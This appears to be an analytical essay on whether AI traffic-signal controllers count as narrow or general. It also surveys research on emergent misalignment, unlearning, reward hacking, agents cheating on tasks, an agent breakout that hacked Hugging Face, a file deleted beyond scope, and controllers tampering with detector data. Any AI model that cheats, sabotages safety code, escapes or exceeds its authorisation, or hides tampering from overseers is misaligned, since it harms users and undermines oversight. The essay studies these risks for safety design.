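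Some cities may only want help with clerical work, such as managing signal timing plans. Fixed-time control is still the most common method, and engineers have to enter many plans for each junction by hand. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) uses a language model to let them manage these plans through chat.

### A model trained on far more than traffic

If the language model can only choose among the eight phase pairs, and a shield checks its choice, its extra knowledge doesn't change the worst sequence of commands it can send. A choice among eight options carries 3 bits. At one choice every 30 seconds, that is 360 bits an hour, about as much as 45 characters of plain text. Engineers can enforce the eight-option limit with a program that reads only the name of the phase pair and discards the rest of the model's answer.

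But a city that discards the rest of the answer loses most of what it gained by using a language model. Under the proposals above, the model would explain itself to operators, which would give it the influence over staff described earlier, and read incident reports, which would give outsiders influence over the model. A report from the public, unlike a vehicle count, could contain an instruction to keep the lights on a certain street green, and the model might follow it.

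A network with eighteen inputs has no information about hospitals, maintenance staff or its own off switch, which is one reason for confidence in its safety. A language model has information about all of them from its training, whether or not the job needs it. Engineers therefore can't rule out that it could work out how to interfere with them, although having the information doesn't give it a reason to.

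A general-purpose model is also harder to test. Engineers can test a small network across a wide range of queue lengths. A language model's prompt can contain anything someone might write in a report, so tests cover a much smaller share of its possible inputs.

### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

A city could avoid these problems if it could train a strong model on traffic data alone. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether networks can always learn a narrow skill from narrow data.

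They used an artificial task in which a network computes parity, meaning whether a group of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input has 64 digits and four switches. Each switch has its own group of four digits, but the network isn't told which digits are in which group. If one switch is on, the network has to give the parity of that switch's group. If all four are on, it has to give the parity of all sixteen digits.

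When the training data included the four simple tasks as well as the combined one, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples, and most of those 27 needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the combined task, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples.

The simple tasks probably help by providing intermediate steps. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four small groups only has to combine four answers. In line with this, networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, because the first layer can compute the four small parities and the second can combine them.

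Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't claim that most real skills behave this way. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a large body of text. Some developers still use models trained this way. Waymo's 2024 experimental driving model, EMMA, builds on Google's Gemini, so this training may help with driving even if it isn't necessary.

The simple tasks in the experiment were also parts of the harder one, so the result supports training a traffic controller on single junctions before a whole district, or on many traffic patterns instead of one, which helped the controller of Kwesiga and colleagues. It does not support adding unrelated subjects such as Roman history. For ordinary signal timing, the evidence favours narrow training, since small networks that learned only from simulated traffic already beat well-tuned actuated control. Broad training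 is more useful for rare events that someone describes in words, such as a burst water main or a parade that has changed its route.

### Cutting a general model down

If the skill needs a general model, engineers could start with one and keep only the relevant part. Pruning deletes parts of a network, usually those whose removal least reduces performance on the chosen task. Distillation instead trains a smaller network to imitate the large network's outputs on that task.

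Pruning away one skill is harder when it shares neurons with another. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and tried to keep one combined task while removing the other. The two tasks often shared neurons. Even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted skill could survive, a little extra training often restored some of the unwanted skill. The result varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point, so an engineer couldn't rely on the method.

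A change to the training largely solved this in the toy networks. Before pruning, the researchers trained further on the wanted task with a penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

where each $g$ is the group of weights $\theta_i$ attached to one neuron. The square root makes it worthwhile to bring all of a neuron's weights to zero together, so neurons that the wanted task doesn't need tend to disappear. Michaud and colleagues could then prune more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted skill in the network they examined.

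They also compared ways of making small networks for more natural tasks. In recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a general network reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons or fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. In predicting Python code, pruning a language model with about a billion parameters and then briefly retraining it was also much more efficient than either alternative. The comparison favours pruning because it assumes the general model has already been trained.

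On the Python task, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant, once the model was trained a little more afterwards. The method therefore found no separate set of Python neurons to keep. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test whether the pruned language models had lost their other abilities. A smaller model is cheaper, but its size alone doesn't show that it can do only one thing.

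### Removing abilities directly

Other researchers start from the abilities they want to remove. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns those abilities, or use unlearning, which changes a trained model to suppress them. Most of this work concerns dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking.

Further training can restore knowledge that a model appeared to have unlearned. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text. It lowered the model's scores on questions about hazardous biology and hacking to near chance and mostly preserved its general abilities. Łucki, Wei and colleagues then showed, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), that further training on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hidden ability. Deeb and Roger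 (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts.

Filtering the training data is harder to undo. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, and filtering caused no obvious loss of other abilities. But the models could still use the missing knowledge if it appeared in the prompt, so giving a filtered model a search engine may restore what the filter removed.

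Filtering the training data requires training a new model, which few cities could afford. A cheaper option is to make an existing model unlearn the unwanted abilities and then distil it, which means training a fresh network to imitate it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the fresh network mostly copies the unlearned model's behaviour without the abilities that unlearning had only hidden. Distillation may therefore be worth the extra compute it needs over unlearning alone when the purpose is safety.

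These methods work best on knowledge the job doesn't need. Removing virology from a traffic controller, for example, would probably not affect how it runs the signals. Planning several steps ahead, predicting what people will do and writing persuasively matter more here, but a model that interprets incidents and advises engineers needs some of each, so an engineer can't simply delete them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

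Engineers who adapt a general model to traffic would normally fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples from the job. Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change how the model behaves outside that task, an effect that Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named *emergent misalignment*.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

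In a control experiment, the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version stayed normal, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. The models that did change seem to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly supply such code. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The resulting model behaved badly when the phrase was present and looked normal in tests without it.

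Follow-up work reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, fewer than Traffic-R1 has. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reversed the effect by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

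None of these studies involved fine-tuning a model on signal timings, and correct timings seem unlikely to have this effect. Flawed rewards are a more plausible cause. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more on unrelated tests. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that cheating learned in training led to more serious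 misbehaviour.

The traffic simulators of Pan and colleagues contained flaws of this kind. When a small network learned to park a car on the ramp, it did no wider damage because it could only set accelerations. If a language model learned a similar trick, the training might also affect how honestly it describes its plans to engineers. Engineers would then have to correct the model's other behaviour as well as the reward.

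### Agents that go beyond the task

A general model can also exceed a narrow assignment even if the city has not fine-tuned it badly. The risk is greatest for agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents with a very narrow assignment broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

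Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that InternetUA reported.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
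| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A city's traffic office could easily have the same problem if it asked an agent to tidy up old timing plans.

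If an agent handled 100 maintenance jobs a month and cheated as often as in these tests, it would cheat about once a month with the best model and about 63 times with the worst. Real rates could be much lower, because the test scenarios have to give agents an opportunity to cheat. Even so, the choice of model would matter a great deal, and any of these models could be deployed under the same job description.

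Instructing a general-purpose model to stay within its job helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. Stricter instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more after a warning than without one. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test equipment. A prompt that tells a model to deal only with traffic is therefore a much weaker limit than a program that accepts only eight commands.

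Weaker models aren't reliably safer either. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat. The researchers suspected that training methods were responsible. When users challenged them, the models called their rule-breaking wrong less than half the time.

OpenAI's recent releases show that safety can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But in September 2026, the company cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization"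 and on how it reported its work to users, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond its instructions without asking for further directions. About nine weeks later, Gray Swan published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in the table. A city whose supplier updates the model automatically would have to repeat its own tests after every update.

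It is harder to tell how common the problem is outside laboratories. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of these reports as overeagerness, and rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% and severe in 3.4%. Neither collection can be used to calculate how often the problem occurs, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

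Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The behaviour also carried over to a new task with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

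If the cooperating agents in Chaoyang district were language models, one per junction, and could read each other's notes, an agent that found a way to make its delay figures look better could spread the trick to the rest. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Traffic agents need only queue lengths and phase times to coordinate, and limiting their messages to these would leave little room to pass on a trick.

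### Bounded services

K. Eric Drexler made the best-known case for keeping AI work in separate, limited pieces. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that very advanced AI could take the form of many services rather than a single agent with long-term goals. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and then stop. Some would develop new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do, while people decided which services to build and how to combine them.

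The AI services Drexler describes can have broad knowledge. A good translator has to know something about medicine, law and cooking, but its task still ends with the translation. Similarly, a general model could propose traffic-signal timings for next Monday and have no further role. A service's limits come from its task, its resources and where its output goes, much as in Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI.

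The usual objection to narrow systems is that general ones will win because they are cheaper and work better. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any domain are now general. General systems are also cheaper when the work is varied. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and serves ten million customers, while a language model for traffic alone costs $5 million and serves 200 cities. Training then costs $100 per customer for the general model and $25,000 per city for the traffic model. Gwern argues that agents outcompete tools and that customers will pay for systems that act without waiting for approval.

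How far this goes depends partly on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model may be a large collection of task-specific circuits, in which case engineers should be able to extract the ones they need and get a narrow system that is just as good. Alternatively, its intelligence may come mainly from one unified algorithm, which could make it difficult to build a narrow system as strong as a general one. The random-pruning result shows that the Python skill was spread across the network, which either possibility could explain.

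The narrow system is cheaper for signal timing itself. The 20 junctions change phase about 14 million times a year, and a small network can make each decision at almost no cost. The general model is worth paying for when the work is occasional and varied, such as planning for a marathon or working out why a bus route is always late. This division of work fits Drexler's proposal, and several of the 2026 designs for language-model traffic control already resemble it.

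Competition is more likely to loosen the limits on the general model than to get the small network replaced. An engineer who is happy with the model's weekly proposals may let it install them, then give it access to the maintenance system so it can fix the problems it finds, and then let it keep notes from week to week. Each step saves time, and a few such steps turn the service into an agent.

Drexler expected AI to be used above all to develop other AI systems. The city could also use a general model this way, to write and train a small controller in a laboratory. Engineers could then test the controller and install it without the general model, so the cabinet would contain only a network that picks phases and a shield that checks them. Engineers would still have to examine the code the general model wrote, since it might contain flaws like those planted in the patches that Overman and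 Bayati tested.

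## How to tell a narrow system from a broad one

A language model that only picks signal phases has a narrow job and broad skills, so whether it counts as a narrow system depends on what the test measures. The usual measures are a system's skills, its goal, its permitted actions and its influence on the world, and they often give different results for the same system. A navigation app can do very little but affects millions of trips. A superintelligence told to fix one junction would have a small goal but the skills to do almost anything.

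### Breadth of skills

Most formal definitions of generality measure skills. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They scored a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. Real traffic would take a very long program to describe, so a perfect traffic controller would score almost nothing unless it could do other things too. That fits the everyday idea of narrowness,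 but $K$ can't be computed in general, so the formula can't classify an actual product.

In 2019, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. A police officer can direct traffic at an unfamiliar junction after watching it for a few minutes. A learned controller may need thousands of simulated runs, which would make it narrow by Chollet's measure even if it manages traffic better than the officer at that junction.

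*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, separates generality from performance. It has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, and ranks performance in each from "emerging" to "superhuman". AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a superhuman narrow system, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was only an emerging general one. A city therefore can't judge how broad a system is from how well it does its job.

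*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and provides a test that people can run. The test covers ten domains worth 10% each. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

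*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory fixes the domains in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling at a few favourable ones. It adds that breadth in this sense means covering many domains, not coping with new conditions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, since a very high score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Five domains at 100% and five at zero average 50%, the same as ten domains at 50%. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

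GPT-5 would also score zero under that stricter formula. That score may be fair as a measure of how closely the model resembles a person, but it would be misleading as a safety test, because a model that can't store new memories can still write a persuasive email.

The best argument for testing skills is that a system can't use an ability it doesn't have. But the tests leave out what the system is connected to. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude actuators and sensors, so a model would get the same score whether it ran on an isolated computer or controlled a power grid. A navigation app would score close to zero, but it can change traffic across a whole city.

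### Scope of the goal

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), distinguish AI systems by the time horizon of their goals. A short-term system produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. A long-term system sets a strategy, as the head of a company does, which nobody can judge with confidence until it has been carried out. They expect AI to have its largest advantage in short-term work, because the distant future is too chaotic for even a very intelligent planner to predict. They therefore think that people with short-term AI tools could compete with a long-term AI.

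They also argue that training on short tasks doesn't normally produce long-term goals. Suppose an AI programmer earns a reward for each module that passes its tests, and after training it also writes the tests for its own future modules. It could write one faulty test, accepting a low reward now to collect easy rewards later. But its training scored each task separately, so it never learned to make that sacrifice.

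In a comment on the essay, alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "narrow" for systems that pursue short, well-scoped goals, however competent they are. He agreed that deliberately building such systems could significantly delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. By this definition, a superintelligence whose goal is to fix one junction by Friday is narrow. The label is reasonable because the system gains nothing by protecting next year's results.

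Christiano's main worry was that the systems' short-term goals might not stay short-term. Suppose a city trains controllers on the delay recorded in the hour after each change, and some of them learn to corrupt the detector data. Engineers discover this weeks later and use those cases in training as examples of what not to do. The controllers may learn not to tamper, or they may learn only not to tamper in ways that people will later discover, which would give them a goal that depends on what happens in the coming weeks.

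Selection alone could have the same result. If 95 of 100 systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them, and the other five have long-term goals and behave well to avoid discovery, removing the systems that tamper leaves only those five. Christiano roughly guessed that there was a 40% chance of a significant tampering problem if developers kept using similar training methods. Edelman replied in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies* that companies would have to ignore a known danger for this to happen. He thought a company using a misaligned AI would suffer much of the harm itself, whereas a company that emits carbon dioxide passes nearly all the harm on to others.

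Short tasks that concern the distant future are also hard to classify. In the same discussion, the researcher Sam Marks described an AI that writes plans for long-term profit. It could learn by imitating human plans, and each job would end when the plan was written. Edelman thought this was closer to a long-term system, because a plan's quality depends on distant results. Marks replied that the AI would have no reason to plot against people in advance, but might still do something catastrophic if it happened to gain enough power. Similarly, a system told to write a twenty-year transport plan by noon would have only a morning's work, but the roads built from the plan could last for generations.

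The scope of a system's goals therefore helps predict what the system has reason to do, but it doesn't limit what the system could do before its deadline.

### Permitted actions and influence

The most useful test for a signal controller is which actions it is permitted to take, because a closed list of commands limits the harm it can do, whatever its skills or goal. But the number of commands doesn't show how much they can affect. The district's lights have about a billion billion settings, which only change which cars may go, while a switch with two settings can cut off the city's power.

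Even the content of a command may not reveal its reach if, as with route advice, people have to act on it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to judge AI by its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. They note that people today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more power because of technology. They think most of AI's benefits and risks come from how people deploy it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

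Narayanan and Kapoor therefore trust limits around a model more than the model's own judgement. They recommend the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task needs. For jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build tightly scoped automatic tools and leave people in charge of the overall system. A signal controller with a shield fits this description.

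They also expect organisations to reject dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. This reasonably describes how cities buy equipment, but Pan and colleagues found that a larger policy can suddenly behave differently from a smaller one. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so serious harm can also come before deployment.

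People ultimately care about a system's influence, but influence is a poor test to apply in advance because a new system has none until someone switches it on. Wide influence also doesn't require AI. For example, starting the school day an hour later would change the morning traffic in every town.

### Combining the tests

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how much a system can do without human direction. AlphaGo is highly intelligent at one game but not general. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits may be both general and intelligent, but it has little autonomy.

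This is why turning a language model into an agent matters so much, since it adds the one property the model lacked. However, Aguirre's test doesn't directly measure influence, so it would raise little concern about a navigation app. Autonomy can also be hard to judge from a system's design. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who have to approve every decision may become a rubber stamp. If an engineer accepts every timing plan without reading it, the system that writes the plans is autonomous in practice.

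An AI system is bounded if people can show in advance that its possible effects will stay within stated limits. In *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), Mateusz describes systems that can have large effects within a chosen domain, obey certain constraints there and have little effect elsewhere. He asks how large the effects can get inside and outside the domain, and whether people could interrupt them in each case. The system is bounded if the answers rule out unacceptable damage.

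For the controller of the 20 junctions, with its shield in place, the answers might be as follows.

| | Limit on the effects | Ability to interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the district | Legal greens, full yellows and waits of at most 120 seconds | Engineers can return to the stored timing plan within minutes |
| Outside the district | No proven limit, because drivers choose how to respond | Slow, because drivers may keep new habits after the old timings return |

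Mateusz wants the limits to be stronger outside the domain, because people usually have less control there, but the traffic controller's limits are stronger inside it. The city could still judge the controller acceptable, because the likely harm outside the domain is congestion on nearby roads, which engineers can measure. But that judgement would rest on estimates instead of a proof.

Mateusz hopes that some systems are capable enough to provide most of the benefits of superintelligence but lack the combination of abilities that would make them impossible to stop. He calls this range the "Goldilocks Zone" and admits that it might not exist. The zone is hardest to reach in domains where the useful abilities are also the dangerous ones, such as surgery or software for life-critical systems. Designers also need to understand the domain well enough to set limits, so he excludes automating AI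 safety research as a whole.

The limits apply to the complete system, and a model may become more or less capable when engineers build it into something larger. Mateusz discusses a proposal to train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI would translate its answers into English, but only those about medical research. Mateusz doesn't take the proposal entirely seriously, but a city could use the same structure with a language model and a filter that accepts only the name of a phase pair. In both designs, the model has broader abilities than the complete system.

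A commenter asked how this differed from corrigibility, which means that an AI doesn't resist being corrected or shut down. Mateusz answered that bounded systems aren't powerful enough to need full corrigibility. The commenter doubted that bounded systems would solve the larger problem, because someone else would still build a more powerful AI, and so thought a bounded AI should aim at a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to prevent that. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are available, so useful bounded systems might change what developers want to build.

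Another participant in the discussion said that an ideal AI would reason extremely well in one narrow domain but be unable to reason about problems such as taking over the world, and that such an AI seems hard to build at present. This is a strong objection to a bounded AI that designs new technology, but a weak one against a signal controller, because small networks already control signals well.

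### Many narrow systems at once

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues want developers to treat limited resources and the division of work among many agents as advantages rather than obstacles. This leaves open whether many limited systems could cause great harm together.

In 2019, Christiano described how people could gradually lose control of the future to systems that pursue easily measured goals. For example, police software might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. People have steered society by reasoning until now, but he expected reasoning developed by trial and error to become more powerful. Society would eventually pursue whatever the systems could measure, even if no single system had seized power.

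The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2021 that a narrow system couldn't hide a rise in crime for years. A system that did so would have to distort survey results, deceive researchers and overcome people who objected, which would take reasoning about as general as a human's. The problem would then be the familiar one of a misaligned general agent. General systems should also be easier to train on vague goals, which would make crude measures less necessary.

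Ngo also doubted that competition would force companies and governments to hand over so much control. Governments already regulate finance and health care heavily to prevent much smaller harms, and the largest technology companies can tolerate some inefficiency. He saw no reason why millions of systems with simple goals should all push society in the same direction, since their effects might mostly cancel out.

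Christiano replied that his argument didn't depend on the systems being narrow, because a general system can also pursue an easily measured goal. He didn't deny that AI would help people steer the future, but he was concerned that people would have a smaller share of the total influence.

Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed steers society towards political polarisation, at least weakly, without being an agent. Christiano answered that this was like saying a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He would count it as steering only if the feed chose posts because of their long-term effect on polarisation. By that standard, a navigation app hardly steers a city, even though it has a large influence on it.

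Much of the remaining disagreement was about measurement. Training needs quick feedback on a huge number of actions, but people can evaluate a system far more thoroughly when deciding whether to keep it in use. For a traffic controller, the quick measure might be the delay each hour, and the thorough one a year-long study of the whole city. Ngo thought that a system trained on quick measures would be unlikely to learn to manipulate the thorough ones. Christiano expected developers to keep adjusting their methods until the systems did well on both. He pointed out that both measure how good the results look to people, so a system could do well on them without doing what people really want. By the end, he wasn't sure how much the two of them disagreed.

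The evidence from traffic supports part of each view. Navigation apps that each look for the fastest route can together make everyone's trip longer, even without general intelligence. But cities have been able to respond with access limits and charges, without interference from the apps. Narrow systems can therefore combine to cause unintended harm, but nothing in the traffic cases suggests that they could also prevent people from correcting it.

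### Six systems compared

The table applies the four tests to six systems. The language-model agent has a fixed weekly task, which is to improve the district's signal timings.

| System | Skills | Goal | Permitted actions | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Learned junction controller | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| 20-junction optimiser | Narrow | Disputed | Narrow | Disputed |
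| Navigation app | Narrow | Disputed | Disputed | Broad |
| Language-model traffic agent | Broad | Narrow | Disputed | Disputed |
| Superintelligence asked to reduce congestion | Broad | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The 20-junction optimiser's goal is disputed because "reduce average delay" has no end date. In practice, training may supply one by giving later rewards less weight. Suppose the controller makes a decision every 30 seconds and each later reward counts 1% less than the one before. A reward an hour away then has about 30% of its full weight, and one a day away has less than a trillionth. If the controller has learned to weight rewards this way, its goal is narrow. Its influence is harder to classify, because better signals can attract drivers from outside the district and move queues onto streets the controller doesn't manage.

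Whether the navigation app is narrow or broad depends on what counts as the system. The route planner's goal is to find a fast route for one trip, but the company that runs it wants more people to use it for years. The app's actions are narrow from a driver's point of view, since it can only suggest routes and the driver can refuse them. But occasional refusals make little difference to the city. If 70% of drivers reliably follow the advice, the app can reroute 700 of every 1,000 cars.

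The language-model agent's permitted actions are narrow if a filter accepts only phase pairs, and broad if the agent can send email, install updates and edit the maintenance records. Its influence also widens with these permissions, although even an agent that only writes reports could affect the whole city through the engineers who read them.

With the superintelligence, almost everything depends on details missing from the request. "Reduce congestion" doesn't specify a place, an amount or a date, so it could mean one junction this morning or every road forever. It also doesn't specify which actions are allowed. A closed list of phases would limit this system too, but engineers would have less reason to be confident that they had found every other way for it to act. The system has no actual influence before it starts work, so a test based only on influence would rank it as safer than a navigation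 app.

### What moves a system across the boundary

Generality is a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the programming effort needed for a new task. With machine learning, for instance, programmers could supply examples instead of working out the rules for each task. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a final step that makes further development unnecessary, because consequential uses such as driving still need years of careful real-world testing.

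There could still be a threshold on the gradient. Barak and Edelman note that simple models of computation differ in what they can compute, but that all models above a certain threshold can compute the same things, given enough time and memory. They think humans crossed a similar threshold that separates them from other animals, but they doubt that AI will cross another that puts it as far above humans as humans are above other animals. If they are wrong, a small improvement to an AI system could have a very large effect.

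The actions a system is permitted to take give a clearer, though not exact, way to tell narrow from broad. A narrow system chooses from a short list of commands that a shield can check, while a broad one can produce messages and code, whose possible effects depend on what it writes.

Mateusz asks how stable a bounded system is, meaning how easily it could leave its limits. The cause could be internal, such as further learning, or external, such as a change in the domain or people modifying the system. The 20-junction optimiser could change in either way. If it only became more skilled, the shield would still limit the worst case.

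Giving the system new actuators would make its worst case worse. If the city let the optimiser set road tolls, the optimiser could reduce delay by making trips too expensive for poorer drivers. The rules about green and yellow lights would not apply to tolls.

Wider access to data can change what a system can do with its existing commands. A controller that receives only the number of cars in each lane has to treat all drivers alike. If it could also read number plates, it might learn which drivers give up driving after a few bad weeks and keep the lights red for those drivers. It could do this using only commands that the shield already allows.

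Linking a system to others can have the largest effect for the least work. Suppose the city connects the optimiser to a navigation app to plan signals and routes together. The optimiser could then influence drivers far outside the district, and the app could rely on green lights it had helped to arrange. Separate safety reviews would miss this, so the city would have to assess the two systems as one. The need for a joint review is easy to overlook because the connection requires no new model or hardware, and an engineer might set up the data feed in an afternoon.

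## How laws and proposed treaties draw the line

Lawmakers need tests that officials can apply before a system causes harm. The European Union's AI Act has two, one based on a system's purpose and one on the range of tasks a model can do. California and New York decide which developers to regulate based on their revenue and the computing power used to train their models. Proposals to ban superintelligence also tend to use computing power as a test.

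### High-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III. High-risk systems are legal but must meet extra requirements. The list, as it appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes AI meant to be a safety component in managing and operating road traffic.

It is unclear whether this covers the controller for the 20 junctions, because its stated purpose is to reduce delay. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not an analytics platform that looks for ways to improve the flow without directly triggering any changes. The controller fits the first description, but it also fits the draft's exclusion for systems that merely optimise performance.

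Two months after the draft appeared, the EU changed the definition of a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This exception probably determines whether traffic-light systems count as safety components. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), a summary by the European transport partnership ERTICO, mentions the exclusion but not the exception.

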